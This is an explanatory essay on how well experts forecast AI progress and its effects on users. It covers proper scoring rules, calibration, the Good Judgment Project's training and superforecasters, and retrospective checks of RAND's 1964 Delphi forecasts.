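# How well technical experts forecast AI progress and its effects on the people who use it

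## Expertise, forecasts and how forecasting skill is scored

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and what will change for the people who use them. Engineers make these forecasts when they start building a product that will only work if next year's model is better, and governments make them when they decide which risks to prepare for. Many of the forecasts come from domain experts, people trained in the relevant subject, which for AI is usually machine learning.

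Knowing a field and forecasting it are different abilities. A researcher may understand in detail how a language model learns and still be bad at estimating probabilities for its test score next December. Forecasting skill is accuracy over many scored forecasts, relative to a stated baseline. Some people have a lot of it without special knowledge of the field. The usual example is superforecasters, generalists whom tournament organisers selected for their accuracy on earlier questions.

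The subject of the forecast also matters. A capability forecast concerns what a system can do by itself. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and a forecaster could have tried to predict when a later model would pass 85%. (GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023.) A use forecast concerns what changes when people work with the system, such as whether consultants will do their jobs better with GPT-4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, describes a test of this at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with GPT-4 finished more tasks, and at higher quality, when the tasks were within the model's capabilities, but performed substantially worse on tasks outside them. Nobody could have inferred this from the MMLU score.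 A use forecast depends on guesses about people, such as which tasks they will hand over and whether they will notice a wrong answer, and training in machine learning covers little of that.

### When experience produces reliable judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein mostly studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were very good. In 2009 the two psychologists published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a joint attempt to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up a memory that contains the answer. This can work only if the environment offers valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and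 what happens next, and if the person has a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and when researchers went through particular incidents with them, they identified several cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman's early job assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army met neither condition. He felt sure he could tell how each candidate would turn out, even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had negligible validity. This is one reason he and his co-author put so little weight on confidence.

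Cues can be valid even if they leave the outcome uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player's bets pay off more often, even though any one of them can lose. Feedback can also be wrong even when it is fast and clear. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the infection and made his predictions come true.

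Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) had reached a similar view by looking at tasks instead of people. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied experts in static domains such as physics. Shanteau thought this explained why the two literatures disagreed so sharply about whether experts perform well. His review, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. For example, an auditor who is excellent on accounts receivable may do much less well on signs of fraud. *The Importance of the Task in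 Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that human weather forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately, and that differences between the tasks were much greater than differences between the forecasters.

Kahneman and Klein's test applies only roughly to AI researchers' forecasts, because it was written for judgements that come to mind on their own, and most AI forecasts involve some deliberation. Still, someone who deliberates also needs regularities to reason from and outcomes to learn from. Writing about expertise in general, Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only where the task is itself predictable.

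The conditions for forecasting next month's experiment look decent. The researcher has seen many similar runs, the early part of a training curve gives some indication of the rest, and the results come in days or weeks. But an experiment worth running usually contains something new, and a researcher who did not write down a prediction beforehand can easily misremember having expected whatever happened.

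Next year's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which developers test AI systems) is harder to forecast. Forecasters have some cues, since performance has improved fairly regularly with the computing power used in training. But each benchmark yields perhaps one outcome a year to check forecasts against. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the top systems all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. A researcher therefore gets only one or two chances to forecast a benchmark's scores before it saturates.

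Forecasters have no feedback on their predictions about AI in 2040, because no fourteen-year forecast about large language models has reached its target date. Kahneman and Klein write that finance professionals and intelligence analysts grow confident from plentiful feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A researcher who is right about experiments most weeks could easily become overconfident in the same way when answering a survey about when machines will outperform people at everything.

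Forecasts of how AI affects its users can go wrong even at short range. An engineer who watches a colleague finish a task with an AI assistant does not see how long the colleague would have taken without it. Unless someone arranges a comparison, the engineer gets no feedback on a forecast of the time saved.

### What makes a question scorable

Forecasters who lack clear feedback can create some by writing better questions. A question can be scored if it has a deadline, a threshold that separates yes from no, and a source that will determine the answer. The

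claim "AI will soon transform science" can't be scored because it has none of these.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an ongoing contest in which language models and people forecast the same events. Many of its questions come from a template. One question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date. The count comes from ACLED, a database of conflict events, so even people who disagree about the situation in Niger can look up the answer and agree on it. The question then resolves, and anyone who gave a probability can be scored.

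Forecasting questions about AI need especially detailed rules for deciding the answer. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and that it differed substantially from the version Meta released. A question about "Llama 4's rank" would therefore have had two defensible answers. Question writers also have to specify how many attempts a system gets, which tools it may use, and what happens if somebody corrects the benchmark midyear.

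Precise questions can also miss what people care about. Whether a system will score above 90% on MMLU by a certain date is a precise question, but hardly anyone cares about the score except as a sign of what the system knows. In one test that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the exam during training. A forecaster could therefore predict the score correctly and still be wrong about how much the system knows. For a forecast of how AI affects its users, the threshold would be a measured difference between people with the tool and people without it, and the source would be the published result of a trial. Resolving such a question costs far more than checking a leaderboard.

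### Scoring a probability

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Write $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, with $y=1$ if the event happened and $y=0$ if it did not. The score for one question is

$$(p-y)^2$$

and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Somebody who is certain and right scores 0, somebody who is certain and wrong scores 1, and always saying 50% yields 0.25.

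A second version of the Brier score regularly causes confusion. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no question contributes one error for "yes" and an identical one for "no". This doubles every score, so the range becomes 0 to 2 and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. (The paper also flips the sign, so that higher is better.) A published score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always saying 50% on the original scale, but clearly better on the doubled one.

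The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives a 90% probability to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.81 and her log score, using natural logarithms, is 2.3. If she gives it 99%, her Brier score rises only to 0.98, but her log score doubles to 4.6. At 100%, her log score is infinite. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that, among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

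Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best result by stating what she really believes. For Brier the proof takes one line. If she believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $p=q$. Scoring forecasts by the plain distance between $p$ and $y$ would instead reward exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a distance of 0.42, but if she says 100%, she expects 0.30. Everyone in a tournament with that rule should round every forecast to 0% or 100%, so the organisers would learn very little about what anyone thought.

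Gneiting and Raftery show how badly improper scoring rules can mislead forecasters. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each based on five runs of a weather model. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread among the runs suggested, so a sensible forecaster would widen the spread. Gneiting and Raftery then looked for the multiple of the spread that gave the best average score. Under four proper rules, it was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper rules, which credit the forecaster for probability placed on or near the value that occurred, the best multiples were 0.05 and 0.02. A forecaster seeking the best score under those two rules would have claimed near-certainty about pressures that the model typically missed by about 3 millibars.

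Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster gave all ten a 99% chance while another gave all ten 75%. Lower scores are better under both the Brier and log rules, so the first forecaster does better on Brier (0.098 to 0.113) but worse on the log score (0.47 to 0.40). Neither ranking is a mistake, and which one to prefer depends on how bad it is to be nearly certain and wrong, which is very bad for some AI risks.

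### Scoring a number

Many questions about AI ask for a quantity, such as a company's revenue or the top score on a benchmark, and forecasters often answer with quantiles. A forecaster whose 90% quantile is 80 points thinks there is a 90% chance that the result will come in at or below 80. The quantile score, also called the pinball score, compares the stated quantile $r$ at level $\alpha$ with the outcome $x$:

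$$\alpha(x-r)\ \text{ if } x\ge r,\qquad (1-\alpha)(r-x)\ \text{ if } x<r.$$

Lower scores are again better. If the result is 90, it exceeds her limit by ten points and she scores $0.9\times 10=9$. If the result is 70, she scores only $0.1\times 10=1$. She again gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Raising $r$ slightly adds a little to her score when the outcome falls below it and subtracts nine times as much when the outcome lies above it, and these effects balance where she thinks the chance of falling below is 90%. At the 50% level, the score is half the distance between her median and the outcome.

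Gneiting and Raftery also derive a proper score for intervals, which are defined by two quantiles. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 60 to 80 scores 20 if it contains the outcome, and 80 if the outcome is 83.

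Counting how often intervals contain the truth and preferring the narrower ones can favor the worse forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery tried three ways of drawing 95% intervals for an artificial series, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three contained the truth almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average had intervals that shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile. It received a larger penalty (10.64) than the method that followed the true uncertainty at every step (9.55).

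### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

A Brier score mixes together several virtues. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them, and the encyclopedia article *Scoring rule* gives the same three-part split for proper scores in general. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of questions that received probability $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the share of those that came true, and let $\bar{o}$ be the share that came true among all $N$ questions. Then

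$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2+\bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

The first term is calibration error. It is zero if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and the same is true for every other probability the forecaster uses. The second term is discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution". It is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, and it is subtracted because more discrimination improves the score. The third term is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

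For example, two forecasters might each estimate the chances of the same ten events, four of which happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 40% chance. Forecaster B gives an 80% chance to five events, four of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other five, none of which do.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
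| B | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.085 |

A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. B is by far the better forecaster, despite a small calibration error from giving 10% to a group of events that never happened. Being "well calibrated" is therefore weaker evidence of an expert's or a crowd's skill than it sounds, because a person can achieve it by learning the base rate and repeating it.

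A is still useful as a baseline, a simple forecast for others to beat. Meteorologists express the comparison as a skill score, which is 0 for matching the baseline and 1 for a perfect forecast. Forecaster B's skill score against A is $1-0.085/0.24$, or about 0.65. This comparison slightly favours A, because nobody knew the 40% in advance. In a fair contest, the organisers fix the baseline before the outcomes are known. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score. However, Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score, the gains from gaming it become negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

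Whether an expert appears skilled at forecasting AI can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Benchmark scores have mostly gone up, so almost anyone beats a forecast of no change. A forecast that the trend will continue is much harder to beat, and an expert who beats the first baseline may not improve on the second.

Experts do not reliably beat simple rules. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this to formulas applying weak cues more consistently than people do. They also list conditions for using formulas safely, including that circumstances are unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete.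 An AI trend line may well fail that condition, so experts could do better than the trend line if they can tell when the trend is about to break.

### What a score cannot show

Ten questions are very few, and a forecaster who does very well on so few may just have been lucky. Even if each of the five events B put at 80% really has an 80% chance of happening, there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer of them happen. If one more had not happened, her Brier score would have been 0.145 instead of 0.085, with no change in her ability.

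Comparing forecasters' scores is also fair only when they answered the same questions, as Gneiting and Raftery stress, because some things are easier to predict than others. A forecaster who skips the hard questions will look good. Karger and colleagues therefore require every language model to answer the whole set. If a model leaves out a question drawn from one of their datasets, they enter a forecast of 50%.

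Correlation between questions is harder to deal with. Karger and colleagues point out that whether the American stock market reaches a new high probably has no connection with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but has a lot to do with whether the United States enters a recession. AI questions tend to be connected in the way the stock market and a recession are. Ten questions about ten benchmarks may all depend on whether one laboratory releases its new model before the end of December, and a forecaster who guessed that one thing correctly would score well on all ten. If the scores on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of scores on two independent questions. Many of the contests that compare AI experts with other forecasters cover one field over one or two years, so their effective sample is smaller than the number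 of questions suggests.

Forecasts of distant, one-off events cannot be scored in advance. Sarma and colleagues make this point about artificial general intelligence, which they define roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of forecasting its arrival date. Good calibration on short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark results, does not guarantee good calibration about 2040. Sarma and colleagues also find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the field, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting.

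Forecasts can be scored provisionally before a question resolves, but this helps little with questions that take many years. While a prediction-market question is open, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the market's latest crowd forecast. They argue that crowds get closer to the truth as the closing date approaches, which is reasonable for a question that closes in a few months. On a question about 2040, the provisional score would mostly measure how closely a forecaster agrees with the crowd.

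## How the Good Judgment tournaments selected and trained forecasters

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people whose work involved forecasting to make predictions about politics and economics that he could later check. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the total as more than 82,000. Both figures are probably right because, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Counting each rating separately would turn 28,000 predictions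 into 84,000.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, which makes random guessing look better than it would if the options included, say, a million per cent growth in GDP. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, grants this but thinks extrapolation is the baseline that matters, and the experts did poorly against it.

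Experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their qualifications, ideology or access to classified information did. Tetlock called the more accurate group foxes. They drew on many sources and analytical tools, and they talked in terms of probabilities. The others, the hedgehogs, applied one favourite idea to everything and were much readier to call an outcome certain or impossible. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about the book, lists their scores on a scale where higher is better. On average, foxes scored 0.015, which was better than hedgehogs (−0.025) and random guessing (−0.01) but worse than cautious extrapolation (0.035) and the best statistical models (0.07).

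Knowledge still helped up to a point. Collins mentions that Berkeley undergraduates, Tetlock's stand-in for people without expertise, did very badly. Gardner and Tetlock think that the benefit of knowing more levels off at around what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows. But Tetlock had only observed how his experts thought, so testing whether people could learn to forecast better required an experiment.

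### The tournament and its experiments

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a four-year forecasting tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

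The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people. They were generalists but not representative of the public, since 83% were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 of the participants and finds that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

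A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The project averaged the doubled Brier score (0 to 2) over all the days a question was open, so forecasters who were right early scored better. Anyone who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, and leader boards encouraged competition.

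In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to receive probability training, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that discussed questions online. Others traded in prediction markets, which Mellers and colleagues leave out of their results. In the second year, the project kept the most effective methods and added elite teams of superforecasters. Average Brier scores for that year, on questions open for at least a month, were as follows:

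| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8%. Joining a team lowered the score of untrained people by about 18%, and training and teamwork together lowered it by about 28%. In the first week, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams, and in the last week training made no visible difference to teams. These are raw averages, which don't account for forecasters choosing which questions to answer. When Mellers and colleagues corrected for this by standardising scores within each question, both training and teamwork still helped.

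In the first year, people who saw the distribution of other forecasts did better than those who saw no other forecasts, but worse than those in teams. Team members were also taught to give constructive criticism and hold one another to high standards of evidence, so a group of engineers who are only told to discuss their forecasts may improve less.

### What 45 minutes of training taught

The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events had happened before, and to average estimates from polls, models and experts. It also covered trend extrapolation and common errors such as overconfidence. Later versions took no more than about an hour and focused more on updating on new evidence and on post-mortems, in which a forecaster reviews what went wrong. Over the four years of the tournament, trained people working alone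 scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones.

Nobody knows which parts of the course improved accuracy. In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used to explain each forecast. Forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events scored better, while those explained with principles from an added module on politics did not. Forecasts with post-mortems scored worse, probably because people write post-mortems after bad forecasts. Since forecasters chose when to use each principle, these differences in score may not be effects of the principles.

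People who practiced more by revising their forecasts on the same question were more accurate, but having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference to accuracy.

### One forecast, step by step

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that on 1 March a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that some AI system will score at least 80% on a benchmark by 31 December. The best score so far is 66%.

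She starts with the base rate. She finds 20 earlier cases in which the best score on a benchmark was about 14 points below a round number with ten months to go. In 8 of them, or 40%, a system reached that number in time.

Then she looks at the trend. The best score has risen by 1.5 points a month, and at that rate it would reach 81% by the deadline. The errors in past extrapolations of this kind had a standard deviation of 7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 80% is about 56%. The two estimates rest partly on the same history, so she averages them instead of treating them as separate evidence, and gets 48%.

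She then turns to evidence specific to this case. The laboratory with the best score has announced a new model for the summer. She judges such an announcement to be 1.5 times as likely if a system will reach the threshold as if none will. She chooses a ratio this small because laboratories announce models often and the trend already includes earlier releases. Her odds rise from 48:52 to 72:52, which is a probability of 58%.

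The new model arrives in July and scores 71%. On 1 August, with five months left, she starts her forecast over. Extending the trend now gives 78.5%, and with a standard deviation of 5 points for the shorter period, the chance of reaching 80% is 38%. The rate in similar past cases is 30%. She averages the two and forecasts 34%. She doesn't adjust further for the announcement, because the 71% is the announced model's score.

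The best score on 31 December is 77%, so the answer is no. She forecast 58% for 153 days and then 34% for another 153, which gives her a Brier score of 0.45 on the tournament's scale. Without the update she would have scored 0.67, worse than always saying 50%. In her post-mortem she notes that she may have given the announcement too much weight. One case is weak evidence of that, so she should check how her other forecasts based on announcements turned out before changing how she forecasts.

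### Selecting superforecasters

After the first year, the project put the five best forecasters from each experimental condition, 60 people in all, into five teams of twelve. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports no sign of this two years in a row.

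The superforecasters' lead is good evidence that some people forecast better than others, but it overstates how much better they were when the project selected them. After selection, they also had a flattering title and excellent teammates, and they put in more effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on regular teams, and answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61. The project did not keep a random half of its best forecasters on regular teams, so researchers cannot use its data to separate talent from the effects of the new environment. The benefits of the elite teams could have hidden some regression to the mean.

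### Combining a group's forecasts

The Good Judgment Project submitted combined forecasts, and part of its success came from how it combined them. The simplest method is to take the average. For a single question, the Brier score of the average forecast equals the average of the members' scores minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, their scores average 0.117, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The average forecast never scores worse than the members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. The median has no such guarantee, but one extreme forecast can barely move it.

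Giving more weight to forecasters with good records helps if those records reflect skill, and it takes many questions to establish that they do. Mellers and colleagues' best algorithm weighted forecasters differently, discounted older forecasts, and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, a step known as extremizing.

Extremizing sounds reckless, since forecasters are usually overconfident already. But suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Each piece favours the event by 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would put the odds at 49 to 9, or 84%, yet the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. One common formula for correcting this replaces the average $p$ with

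$$\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a},$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. With $a=2$, it turns 70% into 84%.

Random error is another reason to extremize. A person who should say 97% can err upwards by only 3 points but downwards by much more, so errors tend to pull a confident group's average towards 50%. How far to move the average back out depends on how much the forecasters know in common. If two forecasters moved to 70% because they had read the same article, then 70% was the right answer and extremizing makes it worse. AI researchers who follow the same leaderboards and laboratory announcements may be in nearly the same position.

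### Noise, bias and information

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tried to work out why the project's methods improved accuracy. They illustrate their model with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no other knowledge, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first flip, she should say 0% or 50%, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. If she mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one, her forecasts vary just as much but independently of the outcome, and this variation is noise. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36% when she knows nothing else, and her forecasts have a bias because they are too high on average.

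For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity $Z^*$, with a variance of 1, that sums up everything relevant. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. The forecaster relies on her own reading of the evidence, $Z$, and the three components are

$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\qquad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*),$$

$$\text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*).$$

The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own noise and bias. A forecaster who knew her readings were noisy would make more cautious forecasts to compensate, and in the data these would be indistinguishable from the forecasts of someone with no noise but less information.

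Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The three components interact, so the effect attributed to each depends on the order in which they change. The researchers therefore averaged over all six possible orders. The table shows how much the change in each component reduced the comparison group's expected Brier score.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
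|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: trained against untrained | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Teams: trained against untrained | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Trained: teams against people alone | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Training improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. This surprised the project's researchers, who had designed the training to correct biases. Noise reduction also accounted for the largest share of the accuracy gains for teams and superforecasters. The 10% share attributed to superforecasters' lower bias is uncertain, since the model gives only a 73% probability that they were less biased than trained teams.

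Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise and use "bias" only for probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Teaching people to say 80% instead of an overconfident 95% therefore counts as reducing noise, even though most psychologists would call overconfidence a bias. The model also treats anything it does not otherwise account for as noise, which could include systematic errors. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked the model on simulated and experimental data. I trust the finding that training added little information more than I trust the finding that it did not change bias.

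Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the same approach in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* to study why combining forecasts works. They found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

In about the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than regular teams because they pushed their forecasts for unlikely events too close to 0%. Satopää and colleagues suggest that competition for first place may have caused this, but they cannot confirm it. Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants to come first may prefer to gamble. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score in the likely case that the event doesn't happen, and greatly worsens it if the event does. A forecaster who does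 this repeatedly may top the leaderboard if none of the events happen.

### Does calibration feedback work?

Tournament forecasters were well calibrated overall, but when they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues think the forecasters were well calibrated partly because they could see their Brier scores. But everyone in the tournament got this feedback, so there is no group without it to compare them with.

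Earlier studies reached different conclusions about feedback, partly because they tested different kinds. Telling people the right answer after each judgement seems to do little for their calibration. It has worked better to show someone that, for example, the events she put at 90% happened 70% of the time, usually along with instruction. But measuring one person's errors well enough to give that kind of feedback often takes 100 or more judgements, and someone who forecasts the yearly results of a few benchmarks would need decades to make that many.

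*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a November 2026 preprint, tested a cheaper method. The researchers asked 300 online participants with no medical training to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Participants first made 100 judgements and saw the right answer after each. For the next 100, they saw the prediction of an image-recognition system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged 180 images with no help.

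The researchers randomly varied the form of the system's predictions. One group saw its original probabilities, which were far too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and so were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups barely changed. At first, participants classified about 70% of the images correctly but gave nearly half of them a probability of 10% or less, or 90% or more. Seeing probabilities from a system whose high confidence was justified did not correct this overconfidence. Participants who saw the cautious system copied its level of confidence, which was closer to what their own accuracy justified.

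The pattern fits people moving all their answers towards 50%. They did not learn which cells were hard to judge, and discrimination improved no more in the cautious group than in the others. Moving answers towards 50% still helps someone who is overconfident, but it would presumably make an underconfident person worse. The experiment tested people in the same session, on a task with a right answer already available, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last a week or carry over to forecasting.

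### Intelligence analysts and technology questions

The experiments described here compared superforecasters with other volunteers. They therefore cannot support the claim, common among admirers of the Good Judgment Project, that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Tetlock's earlier study included intelligence analysts but no superforecasters, and access to classified information did not separate its better forecasters from its worse ones. A fair test would give both groups the same questions on the same days and combine their forecasts in the same way. Comparing a pooled and extremized forecast from one group with individual forecasts from the other would mostly measure the benefit of pooling.

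The results are only indirect evidence about technology forecasting. IARPA chose questions on varied subjects, from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, so that specialist knowledge would matter as little as possible. The gains therefore don't depend on one narrow subject. But Mellers and colleagues report no separate result for technology, and few questions stayed open for even a year.

I expect the reduction in noise to carry over best to AI questions, since averaging estimates and using probabilities consistently should help on any subject. Lessons about how often things change may carry over badly. Satopää and colleagues estimate that about 19% of their questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups of forecasters expected too much change. A forecaster who learned from those questions to bet on the status quo would do badly on AI benchmarks, where the record score usually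 rises within a year. Superforecasters' results on AI questions are a better test of whether they can adjust.

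## Past technology forecasts checked against what happened

Experts predicted dates for future inventions long before forecasting tournaments existed, and many of those dates have now passed. Researchers who checked the predictions found hit rates from 14% to about 80%. Much of this range comes from differences in what they counted as a forecast and as a hit.

### RAND's Delphi study of 1964

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, began asking experts to forecast developments over the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the method, called Delphi. Without meeting, the experts answer a questionnaire, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Those who disagree with the majority can give reasons, which go out with the next round. The anonymity is meant to stop experts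 from deferring to an eminent colleague or defending an opinion only because they have already stated it in public.

RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the respondents worked or consulted for RAND. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and weapons, went through four rounds about two months apart. The science panel first suggested breakthroughs that were needed and feasible within 50 years, producing a list of 49. Each member then estimated the probability of each breakthrough happening in each of a series of periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which that member gave it a 50% chance. The median year for widespread use of personality-changing drugs was initially 2050. It moved to 2000 and then to 1983 as the organisers reworded the item and later passed on the minority's reasons for disagreeing.

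When questions were repeated, the spread of answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width, but this doesn't show that the answers improved. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that where RAND could check accuracy, it rose with each round. *Delphi Critique*, a much more hostile review of the Delphi method, attributes the consensus to group suggestion and cites considerable evidence that lay people's results are mostly indistinguishable from experts'.

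The space panel agreed most closely about the next 15 years, probably because its members expected to keep to a firm timetable. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, but the permanent lunar base that Gordon and Helmer described for 1984 was never built. The automation panel's median forecast for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 was 1990, but no machine could do this even in 2000.

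Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the study's forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a 1964 forecast about 1984, that meant between 1978 and 1990. About 16% succeeded. (The exact number is 9, 10 or 11, because Mullins's tables disagree.)

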